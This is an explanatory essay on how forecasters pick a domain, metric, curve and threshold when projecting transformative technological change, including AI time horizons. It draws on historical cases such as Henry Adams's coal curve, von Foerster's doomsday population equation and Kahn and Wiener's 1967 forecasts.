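# Which Domain of Technological Change to Extrapolate When Forecasting Transformative Progress

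## What does it mean to choose a domain to extrapolate?

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict when a machine, material or technique will appear, how well it will perform and how fast it will spread. According to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), it became an organised discipline after the Second World War because the US government wanted to identify the technologies that would matter most to its military. One common method, trend extrapolation, fits a line or curve to past measurements of some quantity and extends it into the future. Moore's law, by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is the standard example. The method assumes that past trends will continue, and the Council warns that extrapolation becomes harder when the forces that drove the trend change.

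Most extrapolations predict a quantity from its own past values, as when an engineer uses the past cost of solar panels to project their future cost. A forecaster who expects technology to transform the world, on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, cannot do this because nobody has a yearly series of "transformation" to extend. The forecaster has to measure something else and argue that it bears on the outcome. Forecasters have used computing power, energy use, travel speed, world output and the measured abilities of artificial intelligence (AI), and the choice can move the predicted date by decades.

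### The parts of the forecast

A forecast made by extrapolation has five parts. The domain is the area of technological change whose history the forecaster projects, such as computing or energy. The metric is the quantity measured in that domain, which for computing might be calculations per second per dollar. The curve is fitted to past values of the metric and extended to predict future ones. The threshold is the level of the metric at which the forecaster supposes the target, the change they want to predict, will occur. The lag is the delay between the metric's movement and the matching movement in the target. Someone who expects machines to replace most human labour might project the price of computing along an exponential curve, use an estimate of the human brain's computing power as the threshold, and allow ten years for businesses to adopt the machines. The forecaster can test only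 the curve directly against past data, and usually has to support the threshold and the lag by argument.

Some metrics can be measured more directly than others. Transistors can be counted, but an AI system's time horizon has to be estimated. This metric, from the Berkeley research non-profit METR, is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the estimate depends on a statistical model of how difficulty rises with task length. They reanalysed 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the systems hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.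 A straight line on a chart of time horizons can hide this uneven progress.

The lag between a technological change and its effects also complicates forecasts, because forecasters do not always date the same moment. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on AI risk, notes that the transformation brought by the industrial revolution may have been all but inevitable by 1810, well before most of its effects had arrived. Two people can agree on the curve and the threshold but give dates decades apart if one dates the point of no return and the other dates the change in living standards.

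### The curves, and why early data seldom separate them

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage a year, so the doubling time never changes and the curve is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. It rarely lasts. The textbook *Forecasting and Management of Technology*, in *Growth Models*, treats Moore's law as an important exception so far and describes the S-curve as the more common pattern: slow growth at first, then rapid growth, then a levelling off at a limit. The best-known S-curve is the logistic, whose rate of growth is

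dy/dt = k(1 − y/L)y,

where y is the metric, k the initial growth rate and L the ceiling. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, and slows from there.

An envelope curve spans several S-curves. MarketingProfs' *Envelope S-Curves*, a practitioners' guide, defines it as the curve connecting the tangents of successive generations of technology that provide the same benefit. For example, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits all perform calculations, and the envelope over them can keep climbing after each levels off if a successor arrives in time.

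In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity grows, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 20 years, the second 10, the third 5, and so on, infinitely many doublings fit within 40 years, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Since no real quantity can become infinite, that date is at most a time by which the pattern must have broken.

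These curves look very similar early on, even though they later diverge widely. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, trace the difficulty to the logistic equation. While y is tiny compared with L, the bracket is almost exactly 1 and the equation reduces to dy/dt = ky, which is exponential growth. Early measurements can therefore be used to estimate k but contain almost no information about L. The paper also describes a family of S-curves in which growth stays purely exponential until the metric reaches half its ceiling. Curves in that family with ceilings of 1, 2 and 5 are identical up to a level of 0.5, so even perfect measurements below that level could not distinguish them. Noise in real data makes the problem worse. In a worked demonstration, *Trying to fit a logistic curve* (2025) reports that a fit to points from before the inflection may fail outright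 or give very wide error ranges.

Sandberg and colleagues found that forecasts of a turning point in growth typically place it too close to the present. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and many later papers announced an imminent peak while production kept rising. In July 2020, a peer-reviewed paper used S-curves to predict a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote, the count was at least ten times as high.

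A dispute over METR's chart shows the problem in current data. METR fitted an exponential to the time horizons of leading AI systems since 2019 and reported a doubling time of about seven months, after comparing the fit with a linear and a hyperbolic one. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to 15 of the same systems and got an inflection point of 6 June 2025, already in the past. The results differ partly because METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while the S-curve fit minimised errors in the horizon itself, which gives most of the weight to the few newest and longest values. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR's chart still showed exponential growth when its last point, for Claude Mythos, was added in May 2026, which is hard to reconcile with an inflection a year earlier.

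Ge and colleagues also offer a richer model that is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for "reasoning", the later practice of training systems to work through problems step by step. They prove that a product of evenly staggered S-curves keeps growing until the last component passes its inflection point and then levels off, so exponential progress would require a continuing supply of breakthroughs. This model and METR's exponential give similar projections until about July 2026, then diverge. Seven years of data were not enough to distinguish a plateau from continued doubling. The paper presents the plateau as a plausible alternative and does not claim to have refuted METR.

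### What "transformative" means

A forecaster needs a definition of transformative technology to judge whether a metric is relevant, but writers have defined it in several incompatible ways. Open Philanthropy defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. It reports that readers tend to underestimate how large a change this means, because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. On six long-run measures of human empowerment and well-being, the change that followed the original industrial revolution was much larger than those around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars.

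In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) thought the word "transformative" covered too much and proposed three levels. All three require change that is irreversible in practice, meaning that no motivated group could undo it. "Narrowly transformative" AI would change one sector, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. "Transformative" AI would change most important parts of life, as electricity did, and its key indicator would be a pervasive rise in economic productivity. Only "radically transformative" AI would match the agricultural or industrial revolution, with a radical change in measures of human progress. The indicators to watch depend on the level, since productivity statistics would be a poor guide to a change in warfare, and a productivity gain on the scale of electricity's would fall well short of the radical level.

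These definitions all concern effects, but others concern what the machines can do. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), an economics paper, defines transformative AI as algorithms that let unaided machines perform every economically valuable task better than humans. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, sets out to forecast AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. If the definition is based on capability, tests of AI systems are the natural metric, and the lag before economic effects needs a separate forecast. Karnofsky also discusses an economic target, "explosive growth", meaning growth in the world economy of more than 30% a year. A forecaster with that target can extrapolate world output and read the threshold off the same series.

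Small changes in the wording of the target can matter as much as the choice of curve. In a 2017 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was about 2061. Among a smaller group asked about the full automation of all occupations, the median was about 2138. Karnofsky, in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, takes the gap as a sign that the respondents were not thinking very hard. He may be right, but two careful forecasters could differ just as much if they didn't notice that they were predicting different things.

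### An invented example with two metrics

Suppose two forecasters want to predict when the same target will be reached. One follows metric A, which doubles every 2 years and must rise 1,000-fold. The other follows metric B, which grows 3% a year and must rise tenfold. Both metrics are invented, but their growth rates are plausible. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) cites measured improvement rates from 3.1% to 65% a year across technologies, and doubling every 2 years is about 41% a year.

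A quantity growing at a yearly rate g takes ln M / ln(1 + g) years to rise M-fold. A thousandfold rise is just under ten doublings, so A needs about 20 years and B about 78. Suppose both forecasters then discover that they set the threshold ten times too low.

| | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | doubles every 2 years | 3% a year |
| Rise needed | 1,000-fold | 10-fold |
| Wait | about 20 years | about 78 years |
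| Wait if the threshold is ten times higher | about 27 years | about 156 years |
| Wait if the doubling time is twice as long | about 40 years | about 156 years |

If the threshold is ten times higher than assumed, A slips by less than 7 years and B by 78. The delay is ln 10 / ln(1 + g) years, where g is the annual growth rate, so an error in the threshold shifts the date less when the trend is fast. This is one reason forecasters favour fast trends. At METR's seven-month doubling time, a tenfold error would move a date by less than two years.

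As the last row of the table shows, the forecasts are less tolerant of errors in the growth rate. If growth runs at half the assumed pace, both waits double, and A's forecaster is wrong by 20 years. A's growth also has to continue for ten more doublings without reaching a ceiling, which early data cannot rule out. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), fitting the trend to only the 2024 and 2025 data brought the forecast date for month-long tasks forward by about 2.5 years, a bigger shift than a tenfold change in the threshold would have caused.

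How fast a domain changes also has no bearing on its relevance. The number of photographs stored on the world's computers might double every 2 years. A forecaster could pick a thousandfold rise as the threshold for transformative change, and changing that threshold would hardly move the forecast date, but the date would still be worthless.

### What happens at a given height

The example assumed that each threshold exists. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?* raises the general objection that a forecaster may know how high a line will be in a given year without knowing what will happen at that height. Its example is perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. Perplexity has fallen along a smooth line, and researchers can project it. But nobody could have worked out in advance which value corresponds to which level of chess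 skill, so researchers had to run the model to find out.

Karnofsky accepts much of this. Transformative AI, he writes, "isn't something we're 'headed for' in any clearly measurable way", since no index of the world's weirdness goes up every year. By contrast, a forecaster can estimate when the world will reach ten billion people by extending the population curve. For AI, he looks instead for underlying quantities that change regularly. He compares this to watching a pan of water heat from 70° to 150° Fahrenheit. The water isn't bubbling yet, but it will at 212°. He also cites the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when case counts were small but growing exponentially, and some people inferred from the growth alone that hospitals would overflow.

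The analogies support the claim that a strange future can approach without visible signs, but they help less with the threshold. Anyone who has boiled water knows about 212°, and anyone forecasting hospital admissions in early 2020 knew that some of the infected would need beds. No one has seen AI transform a world, and people disagree about whether more computing or lower perplexity leads to that outcome. A forecaster who is unsure where the threshold lies can use a range, which adds little uncertainty about the date if the metric changes fast. A thousandfold range spans about 20 years for metric A and more than 230 for metric B. But using a range doesn't resolve the doubt about whether any level of the metric would be enough.

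Karnofsky considers measuring AI ability directly, but concludes that experts would fiercely contest any vertical axis for "impressiveness". He found that AI researchers could disagree about whether the same result was a huge step or a minor one. The date of an automated scientist would be easy to project if AI systems passed school examinations grade by grade, then earned doctorates, then did research worthy of a Nobel Prize. They have not progressed in that order. AI systems reached superhuman chess long before they could reliably tell photographs of dogs from photographs of cats.

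Time horizons have since supplied an axis in units that anyone can understand, but we still lack a threshold. *Where's my ten minute AGI*, written when the best systems had horizons of about an hour, asks why they had not automated real tasks much shorter than that. Part of its answer is that horizons can vary by many orders of magnitude with the kind of task. Also, METR's headline figure is the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, and few employers would hand over a job to a system that unreliable.

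## Which domains did earlier forecasters choose, and how did they fare?

Forecasters have been choosing a domain and projecting it for more than a century, so many of the dates they named have already passed. Some chose energy, population or travel speed. Others drew up long lists of inventions from every field, which later made it possible to compare fields.

### Energy

The American historian Henry Adams chose coal as a physical measure of how fast society was changing. He estimated that the power the world drew from coal doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900 (about 7% growth a year), partly because engineers learned to get three or four times as much work from each ton. He checked this rate against ocean steamers. Passengers in 1905 could cross the ocean on a ship of 30,000 horsepower, and halving that figure every ten years gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which Adams thought accurate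 enough for his purposes.

According to *Is energy the god of progress?* in Engelsberg Ideas, Adams at first projected the steamers' horsepower forward assuming its growth would eventually reach a limit and coal would run short. By 1909 he was using a curve far steeper than an exponential. His essay "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", published posthumously in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919), treats human thought as a substance that changes phase, as ice turns to water and water to steam. In his scheme, a Religious Phase had lasted until about 1600 and a Mechanical Phase from 1600 to 1900, and an Electric Phase was beginning. Adams supposed that the average speed of thought in each phase was the square of its speed in the phase before, so each phase lasted only the square root of its predecessor's length in years.

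The square root of 300 is a little over 17, so the Electric Phase would end in 1917. The square root of 17 is about 4, so an "Ethereal Phase" would end in 1921 and bring thought to "the limit of its possibilities". If the Mechanical Phase ran for another hundred years, to 2000, the Ethereal Phase would end in about 2025.

Both dates have passed, but it is hard to judge Adams right or wrong because he said the end of the last phase might bring either a long stationary period or human control of cosmic forces. His calculation is also flawed regardless of the data, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, so counting in months ends the Electric Phase in 1905, while counting in decades ends it in about 1955. Adams had a real metric, coal, but his dates rest almost entirely on the length of one historical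 period and a rule he adopted for convenience. He said himself that assigning proper values was a job for physicists.

A century later, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall named a trend after Adams. Hall's book *Where Is My Flying Car?*, first published in 2018, describes a "Henry Adams curve" in which the usable energy available to civilisation grew by about 7% a year for some three centuries. He attributes roughly 3 percentage points of this to population growth, 2 to efficiency and 2 to rising energy use per person. His graph of US energy use per person follows a curve of 2% annual growth until the 1970s and then flattens. Hall argues that this flattening held back technology in general, including flying cars, so he treats energy as the lead indicator for progress as a whole.

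Schroeder (2022), in *The Gee-Whiz Energy Graph*, showed that much of the fit came from the way Hall drew the graph. Hall's vertical axis starts at 2 kilowatts per person instead of zero, which more than doubles the apparent rise. His smooth line is a 2% exponential plus a constant 2.5 kilowatts, so when the total is 4 kilowatts, only 1.5 of them are growing at 2% and the line rises only 0.75% a year. Energy use per person from all sources stayed near 4 kilowatts through the nineteenth century, rose unevenly from 1897 to a peak of 12 in 1979, and has since gradually fallen to about 10. Growth from 1897 to 1973 averaged 1.4% a year, a rise of a little under threefold over those 76 years, while 2% a year would have given four and a half.

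Hall defends the graph by arguing that firewood, the largest American source of energy until the 1880s, should not count. This is reasonable if the graph is meant to measure mechanical power, since people burned wood mostly for heat, but then it should also exclude the coal and gas used to heat houses. Schroeder accepts that something striking happened in the 1970s and that American life changed enormously during the decades of rapid growth. He also notes that material life improved in several periods when energy use per head did not rise, which weakens the case for using energy as a leading indicator.

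Hall drew his curve long after the trend had broken, but many professional forecasters made their projections before or during the break. In *What Can History Teach Us?*, Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002) compared forecasters' projections of US energy use in 2000 with the actual figure of 103 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). Almost all the projections were too high, even though this should have been an easy case. The forecasters had decades of good data, and they needed no threshold or lag because they were predicting energy use itself.

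| Forecast | Energy use projected for 2000 (exajoules) | Excess over actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, 1963 | 141 | 37% |
| Dupree and West, last official forecast before the 1973 oil embargo | 201 | 95% |
| Dupree's revision, 1975 | 172 | 67% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson, 1979 | 168 | 63% |

Walter Dupree and James West assumed that energy use would keep growing at 3.6% a year, as it had for the previous two decades, which would double it about every 20 years. Energy use had risen in step with national output for decades, and they expected this to continue. After the embargo, Americans paid more attention to efficiency, and energy use stopped keeping pace with output. The price shock was only part of the problem. The economists Edward Hudson and Dale Jorgenson made their forecast after the embargo and assumed roughly the right oil and electricity prices for 2000, but they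 still overestimated energy use by more than 60%. Later analysts found that models of this type give the correct consumption only if the user enters prices several times higher than the real ones. They blamed the models' inability to represent technological change that the economy itself generates.

A forecast can also look good for a while by luck. The 1963 study from Resources for the Future, a research institute, was almost exactly right about 1980. It assumed steady growth that was too slow for the 1960s and too fast for the 1970s. Those errors cancelled out by 1980, but the forecast then began to drift from the actual figures.

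The physicist Amory Lovins came close to the country's total energy use in 2000 with a scenario meant to show that a low-energy future was possible. He built it from engineering estimates of how much energy the country could save, instead of from the historical trend. But he had energy use falling at the end of the century, when it was rising. He also expected nuclear power to be gone by 2000 and renewables to supply 26% of the total, but nuclear plants were still running and renewables supplied only 7%. Craig and colleagues call his total remarkably accurate, but given these errors, some of that accuracy was probably luck.

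Their review includes a smaller case, a 1960s forecast by the engineer Chauncey Starr. He found that the share of US energy going into electricity had grown by 2.6% a year for many decades, and he extended the trend to 50% in 2000. The actual share was 33%. The flaw should have been apparent at the time, because the same trend would have taken the share past 100% around 2027, but his article did not consider where the growth might stop. The Atomic Energy Commission used similar projections of ever-growing electricity demand to argue for nuclear plants, and by the 1980s orders for new plants had vanished.

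### Population

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois extrapolated the number of people on Earth. They treated population partly as a measure of technology. Biologists usually assume that growth slows as a population becomes crowded, because its members compete for food and space. Von Foerster's group argued that people can communicate, and so can band together against nature, which means that a larger population might grow faster in percentage terms. They wrote this as

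dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k),

where N is the population and a₀ and k are constants. If the 1/k were missing, this would be ordinary exponential growth. With it, the solution is

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k,

which is hyperbolic and becomes infinite at the date t₀. As Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, explains, they fitted the model to 24 published estimates of world population running from the time of Christ to 1958, and the best value of k was almost exactly 1. With k equal to 1, the population doubles each time the remaining interval halves.

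The fit put t₀ at 2026.87, which is Friday, 13 November 2026. The margin of error was 5.5 years either way, so naming the day was a joke. The curve matched the data closely, with a typical deviation of about 7% over two millennia. The group also claimed that Charlemagne, given the equation and the data of his time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This early attempt at hindcasting showed that the estimated date was settling down as data accumulated, but not that the pattern would last until the date arrived.

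TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, published in 1960, reported that von Foerster did not believe the human race would breed itself to infinity and was using the equation to get attention. His group wanted governments to hold the birth rate down to little more than two children per family. The equation nevertheless predicted population well for a long time. Stuart Umpleby, who collected the papers on it, published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987. Willms finds that population was still ahead of the equation's forecast in 1994, halfway between the equation's publication and its predicted date. The equation's values in the table below come from the group's published constants.

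| Start of year | Population by the equation (billions) | Actual population (billions, rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

*End of the world in 2026?* plots the equation against the population record and shows the two diverging at about 2000. For early October 2026, five weeks before the predicted date, the equation implies about 1.7 trillion people, while the world has a little over 8 billion. LatestLY's *End of the World on Friday, November 13, 2026* reports that the date has been circulating on social media as a literal prophecy.

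The equation's failure was visible in the growth rate well before 2000. The equation requires the percentage rate to keep rising, but the actual rate peaked in the 1960s, within a decade of the paper. By 1994 the equation predicted growth of 3% a year, about twice the actual rate. The failure was harder to see in total population, which had started above the predicted curve and took decades to fall below it. Growth slowed mainly because people chose to have fewer children, whereas the usual objection to the equation had been that food or resources would run out.

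*End of the world in 2026?* finds that a doomsday around 2100, with k raised to 1.17, also fits reasonably well. Because such a small change in the exponent can move the date by 70 years, the curve is of little help in predicting a date.

### Speed

In his 1961 essay *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, the American rocket engineer and writer G. Harry Stine traces the serious use of trend curves in research management to the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research in 1953. He recommends them for when "you must sell a screwball concept to management". His first example is the speed at which people can travel, which he calls one of the simplest and most obvious trends to plot. His curve begins in 30,000 BC, when a person could walk at 4 miles an hour and run at about 10.

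The top speed over the following millennia forms an envelope curve. Horses, trains, propeller aircraft, jets and rockets each improved quickly and then levelled off, and each time something faster took over. Chuck Yeager broke the sound barrier in 1947 at about 700 miles an hour, and the crew of Apollo 10 reached about 24,800 miles an hour on their way back from the Moon in 1969. Top speed doubled roughly every 4.3 years between those flights, much faster than in the age of the railways. Anyone extending the curve from the 1940s or 1950s would have correctly expected spaceflight soon, when many people thought it fanciful.

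The same curve of speed against time became useless shortly afterwards. At the growth rate of 1947 to 1969, a crew would reach the speed of light in about 2032, but no crew travelled faster than Apollo 10's for the next half-century. Speeds stopped rising because governments lost interest in paying for further increases, which the curve did not take into account. The speed of light was still tens of thousands of times higher than the record, so the laws of physics were not the obstacle.

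Passengers saw the levelling-off too. In 1939 people normally crossed the Atlantic by liner. Thirty years later they could fly across in six or seven hours, and at the end of the century the flight still took most passengers about that long. Concorde roughly halved the time, but only for the few who could afford it.

Part of the problem is that machines on an envelope curve should all provide the same benefit, and those on the speed curve don't. Trains and jets can carry people on everyday trips, but a moon rocket can't. Hetman (1977), in *Methods of Technological Forecasting*, a report for NATO's aerospace research advisory group, reproduces a scale of seven levels at which a technological forecast can be aimed. Demonstrating a new capability is second on the scale, wide adoption is fifth, and social and economic consequences are sixth. The record speed of a crewed vehicle belongs near the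 bottom. Forecasters who expected it to transform everyday travel were aiming several levels higher, and needed separate evidence about cost and demand.

Hetman also warns that the assumption of continuity behind any extrapolation is hard to justify for social phenomena. Extrapolating an envelope curve requires an especially bold version of that assumption, that a new technology will arrive whenever an old one reaches its limits. The curve doesn't show what that technology will be or who will pay to develop it.

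### A hundred innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn, one of the best-known futurists of his day, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred new technologies they considered "very likely" to arrive before the century ended. The list covers computers, medicine, weapons, transport, materials and leisure. It is close to an experiment in choosing a domain, because the same people made all the forecasts at the same time and for the same date.

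Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, carried out the test. He asked eight people with scientific backgrounds in industry and universities to rate every forecast independently. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, gives the scale they used:

1. "Bingo", a truly remarkable prediction that came true
2. "Okay", a good prediction that came true
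3. "Not Yet", something that might still happen
4. "Oops", just wrong
5. "What?", as in "What were they thinking?"

Albright averaged the eight ratings and counted a forecast as accurate if the average was 2 or lower. About 45% of the forecasts met that threshold. The four best-rated were cheap high-capacity communication, pervasive business use of computers, direct satellite broadcasts to homes, and multiple uses for lasers and masers, which are the microwave equivalent of lasers. The four worst-rated were human hibernation for hours or days, human hibernation for months or years, the use of nuclear explosives for jobs such as excavation and mining, and cheap, reasonably effective ground-based missile defence.

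Accuracy differed widely between fields. Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields: computers and communication, aerospace, defence, materials, health, biotechnology and agriculture, environment, lifestyle, and infrastructure and transport. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. Kahn and Wiener correctly predicted pocket telephones, but they also expected individual flying platforms and artificial moons to light the night.

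Albright's explanation is that the technologies behind computers and communication were steadily becoming more capable and cheaper, and that these trends were already apparent in 1967. Greater capability made more complex applications possible. Lower costs let more people experiment and contribute improvements, which kept the trends going. He advises forecasters to look for similar trends in other technologies.

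Muehlhauser thinks Albright's method is reasonable but is cautious about interpreting the score. Nobody in 1967 asked a panel of experts how likely each innovation was, so there is no baseline for judging whether a forecast of pervasive business computing was bold or safe. If the computing forecasts were mostly safe, their 80% score would be less impressive. Many entries were also vague. The judges agreed well on satellite broadcasts to homes but poorly on items such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". Although Kahn and Wiener denied that they were trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, they wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. Their book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations at roughly even odds, give or take a factor of five (about 17% to 83%). Muehlhauser infers that they must have put the first hundred above 83%.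 If so, a result of 45% shows severe overconfidence.

The best field's record may also partly reflect chance, because Albright compared nine fields and then explained the most successful one. Suppose the hundred forecasts had been spread evenly, about eleven to a field, and each had a 45% chance of success. Any one field would have about a 1.5% chance of getting nine or more right, but there would be about a one in eight chance that at least one of the nine fields did so. Forecasts within a field also tend to succeed or fail together, which makes a lucky cluster more likely. The gap is probably real, but one list isn't enough to establish it firmly.

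### Could anyone have picked computing in 1967?

Albright says the trends in computing were apparent at the time, and Gordon Moore had indeed published his observation about chips in 1965. But Moore had only about six years of data, and other domains had much longer records. US energy use had followed national output closely for decades. The speed envelope was still climbing, with the Moon landing two years away, and world population was higher than von Foerster's equation had predicted. A forecaster who ranked domains by how long and how smoothly they had grown would have had good reason to put energy above computing.

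Falling cost is the more useful part of Albright's rule. It counts against nuclear power, whose promised savings were still a projection in the 1960s and never arrived. But it doesn't single out computing, because electricity had also been getting cheaper in the United States for decades. Checking physical limits wouldn't have helped much either. Craig and colleagues point out that most energy technologies were too far from their thermodynamic limits for those limits to constrain a forecast much.

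Kahn and Wiener had spent five years on this kind of work at the Hudson Institute, and they correctly foresaw much of what computers would do. Yet they put business computing and human hibernation on the same list of "very likely" developments, and they gave no sign of knowing that their computing forecasts were much safer than the rest.

The rule would still have helped a forecaster in 1967 by ruling out hibernation, since there was no record of human hibernation becoming steadily longer and cheaper. Computing and electricity would both have passed. Choosing between them required knowing which trend would last, which Albright learned from the following 33 years. The forecasts that came true in Albright's best field were also about computers and communication themselves. Kahn and Wiener's success there is evidence that progress in computing can be predicted, but it doesn't show whether that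 progress can be used to date changes in other fields.

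## How fast, and how evenly, have different technologies improved?

Albright thought Kahn and Wiener had forecast computing well because its capability was rising and its cost falling at a steady pace. Many other technologies have improved about as steadily, but far more slowly.

### Steady rates

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) collected yearly cost and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, and used them to compare several proposed laws of progress. In its general form, Moore's law holds that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, holds that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles, perhaps because manufacturers learn by doing. The researchers tested the laws by hindcasting,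 which meant fitting each law to the data up to some past year and checking its forecasts against later costs. Hindcasting can also help to compare domains.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The two perform alike because production of most technologies also grows roughly exponentially. Suppose cost falls as e^(−mt) and cumulative production grows as e^(gt), where t is time in years. Cost is then proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −m/g, which is Wright's law. If m is 0.10 and g is 0.30, production doubles every 2.3 years and cost falls by about 21% in that time, so the data fit a fall of 21% per doubling exactly as well as a fall of 10% a year. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also put Wright's law only slightly ahead, and found that the two laws' errors are usually in the same direction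 and of similar size.

If production growth slows, Wright's law predicts that progress will slow too, while Moore's law predicts that it will continue at the same rate. Anyone using Wright's law to predict a date therefore needs to forecast production as well. The difference between the laws matters little for choosing a domain, though, because Nagy and colleagues found that forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

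Improvement rates vary widely too. Koh and Magee had developed a method for information technology that tracks how well successive devices perform a broad function. *A functional approach for studying technological progress* (Koh and Magee, 2008) extends it to energy. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) lists them among several researchers who concluded that many technologies outside computing also improve exponentially, but mostly at much slower rates. Farmer and Lafond's own cost data show the gap between information and energy, and the percentages and halving times below follow from their estimates.

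| Technology | Years of data | Average yearly change in cost | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | −57% | 10 months |
| Hard disk drives | 20 | −44% | 14 months |
| Transistors | 38 | −39% | 17 months |
| Solar panels | 34 | −10% | 7 years |
| Wind turbines (Denmark) | 20 | −4% | 17 years |
| Milk (US) | 79 | −2% | 35 years |
| Crude oil | 23 | +1% | – |
| Nuclear electricity | 20 | +14% | – |

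The price of coal, the fuel behind Henry Adams's curve, has no long-run trend. After inflation, coal cost about the same in the early 2010s as in 1890. The price of solar panels, by contrast, fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. A forecaster who picks "energy" as a domain therefore still has to decide which energy source to follow.

Long records of cost or performance exist for only a few dozen technologies, and hardly any exist in large fields such as software and clinical medicine. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) fills this gap by estimating rates from patents. It groups about 5.1 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2015 by their classes in the American and international classification systems. Each overlap between an American class and an international class counts as a domain if it contains at least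 100 patents. The resulting 1,757 domains cover 97% of the patents.

They then calculated each patent's centrality, a measure of how often it lies on the chains of citations that connect earlier inventions to later ones. Across 30 technologies with measured improvement rates, the fast improvers tended to have more central patents. A regression on those 30 gave the formula

K = e^(6.22X − 4.97) × a small correction,

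where K is the yearly improvement rate and X is the average centrality of the domain's patents, on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising X by 0.1 nearly doubles the estimated rate.

The estimated rates of improvement range from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and skin treatment to 228.8% for network management software. The average is 19%, but a minority of very fast domains pulls it up, and more than 60% of domains improve by less than 12.5% a year. Performance in a typical domain therefore takes six years or more to double. Only 201 domains improve faster than integrated circuits, estimated at 36.5% a year, and more than half of those are in computers and communications. The 20 fastest all involve software. Candles, handles, hammocks and clothes hangers are among the slowest. Electric motors improve by 8.8% a year, batteries and fuel cells by 13.3%, and oil and gas drilling by 6.5%. The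 cost data show a similar gap between energy and information technologies. The number of patents in a domain, a rough guide to research effort, explains only about 2% of the differences in improvement rates.

The ranking is probably more reliable than the individual figures. The highest measured rate was 65% a year, so an estimate of 228.8% probably depends on extrapolating the formula far beyond the data behind it. The method can also miss rapid progress inside a broad field. It gives 5.6% a year for a large domain covering enzymatic methods of making, detecting and copying biological molecules, while the cost of DNA sequencing was more than halving every year. The domain doesn't correspond exactly to sequencing, but a forecaster who relied on the patent figure would have missed the rapid fall in sequencing costs.

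### Forecasting cost as a random walk

A forecaster can't judge how far to trust a projection from a steady average rate alone. Farmer and Lafond aimed to give every forecast a margin of error. They started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount.

The usual way to fit Moore's law is to draw a straight line through the logarithm of cost and treat each year's departure from the line as temporary. On that view a bad year has no effect on the years after it. Farmer and Lafond instead used a random walk with drift:

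y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

Here y is the natural logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change (the drift) and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Each year starts from where the previous year ended, so shocks accumulate. If a materials shortage raises the price of solar panels by 20%, the forecast for every later year also rises by 20%.

To forecast τ years ahead, the model starts from today's value and adds τ times the estimated drift. That estimate is just the total change over the last m years divided by m, so only the first and last observations affect it. If the yearly shocks are independent, the expected squared error is

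K²(τ + τ²/m).

The first term in the bracket comes from future shocks. The second comes from misjudging the drift, an error that recurs in every year of the projection. For a forecast 20 years ahead from 5 yearly changes, the terms are 20 and 80, so most of the expected error comes from having too little past data. With 33 yearly changes, the second term drops to about 12.

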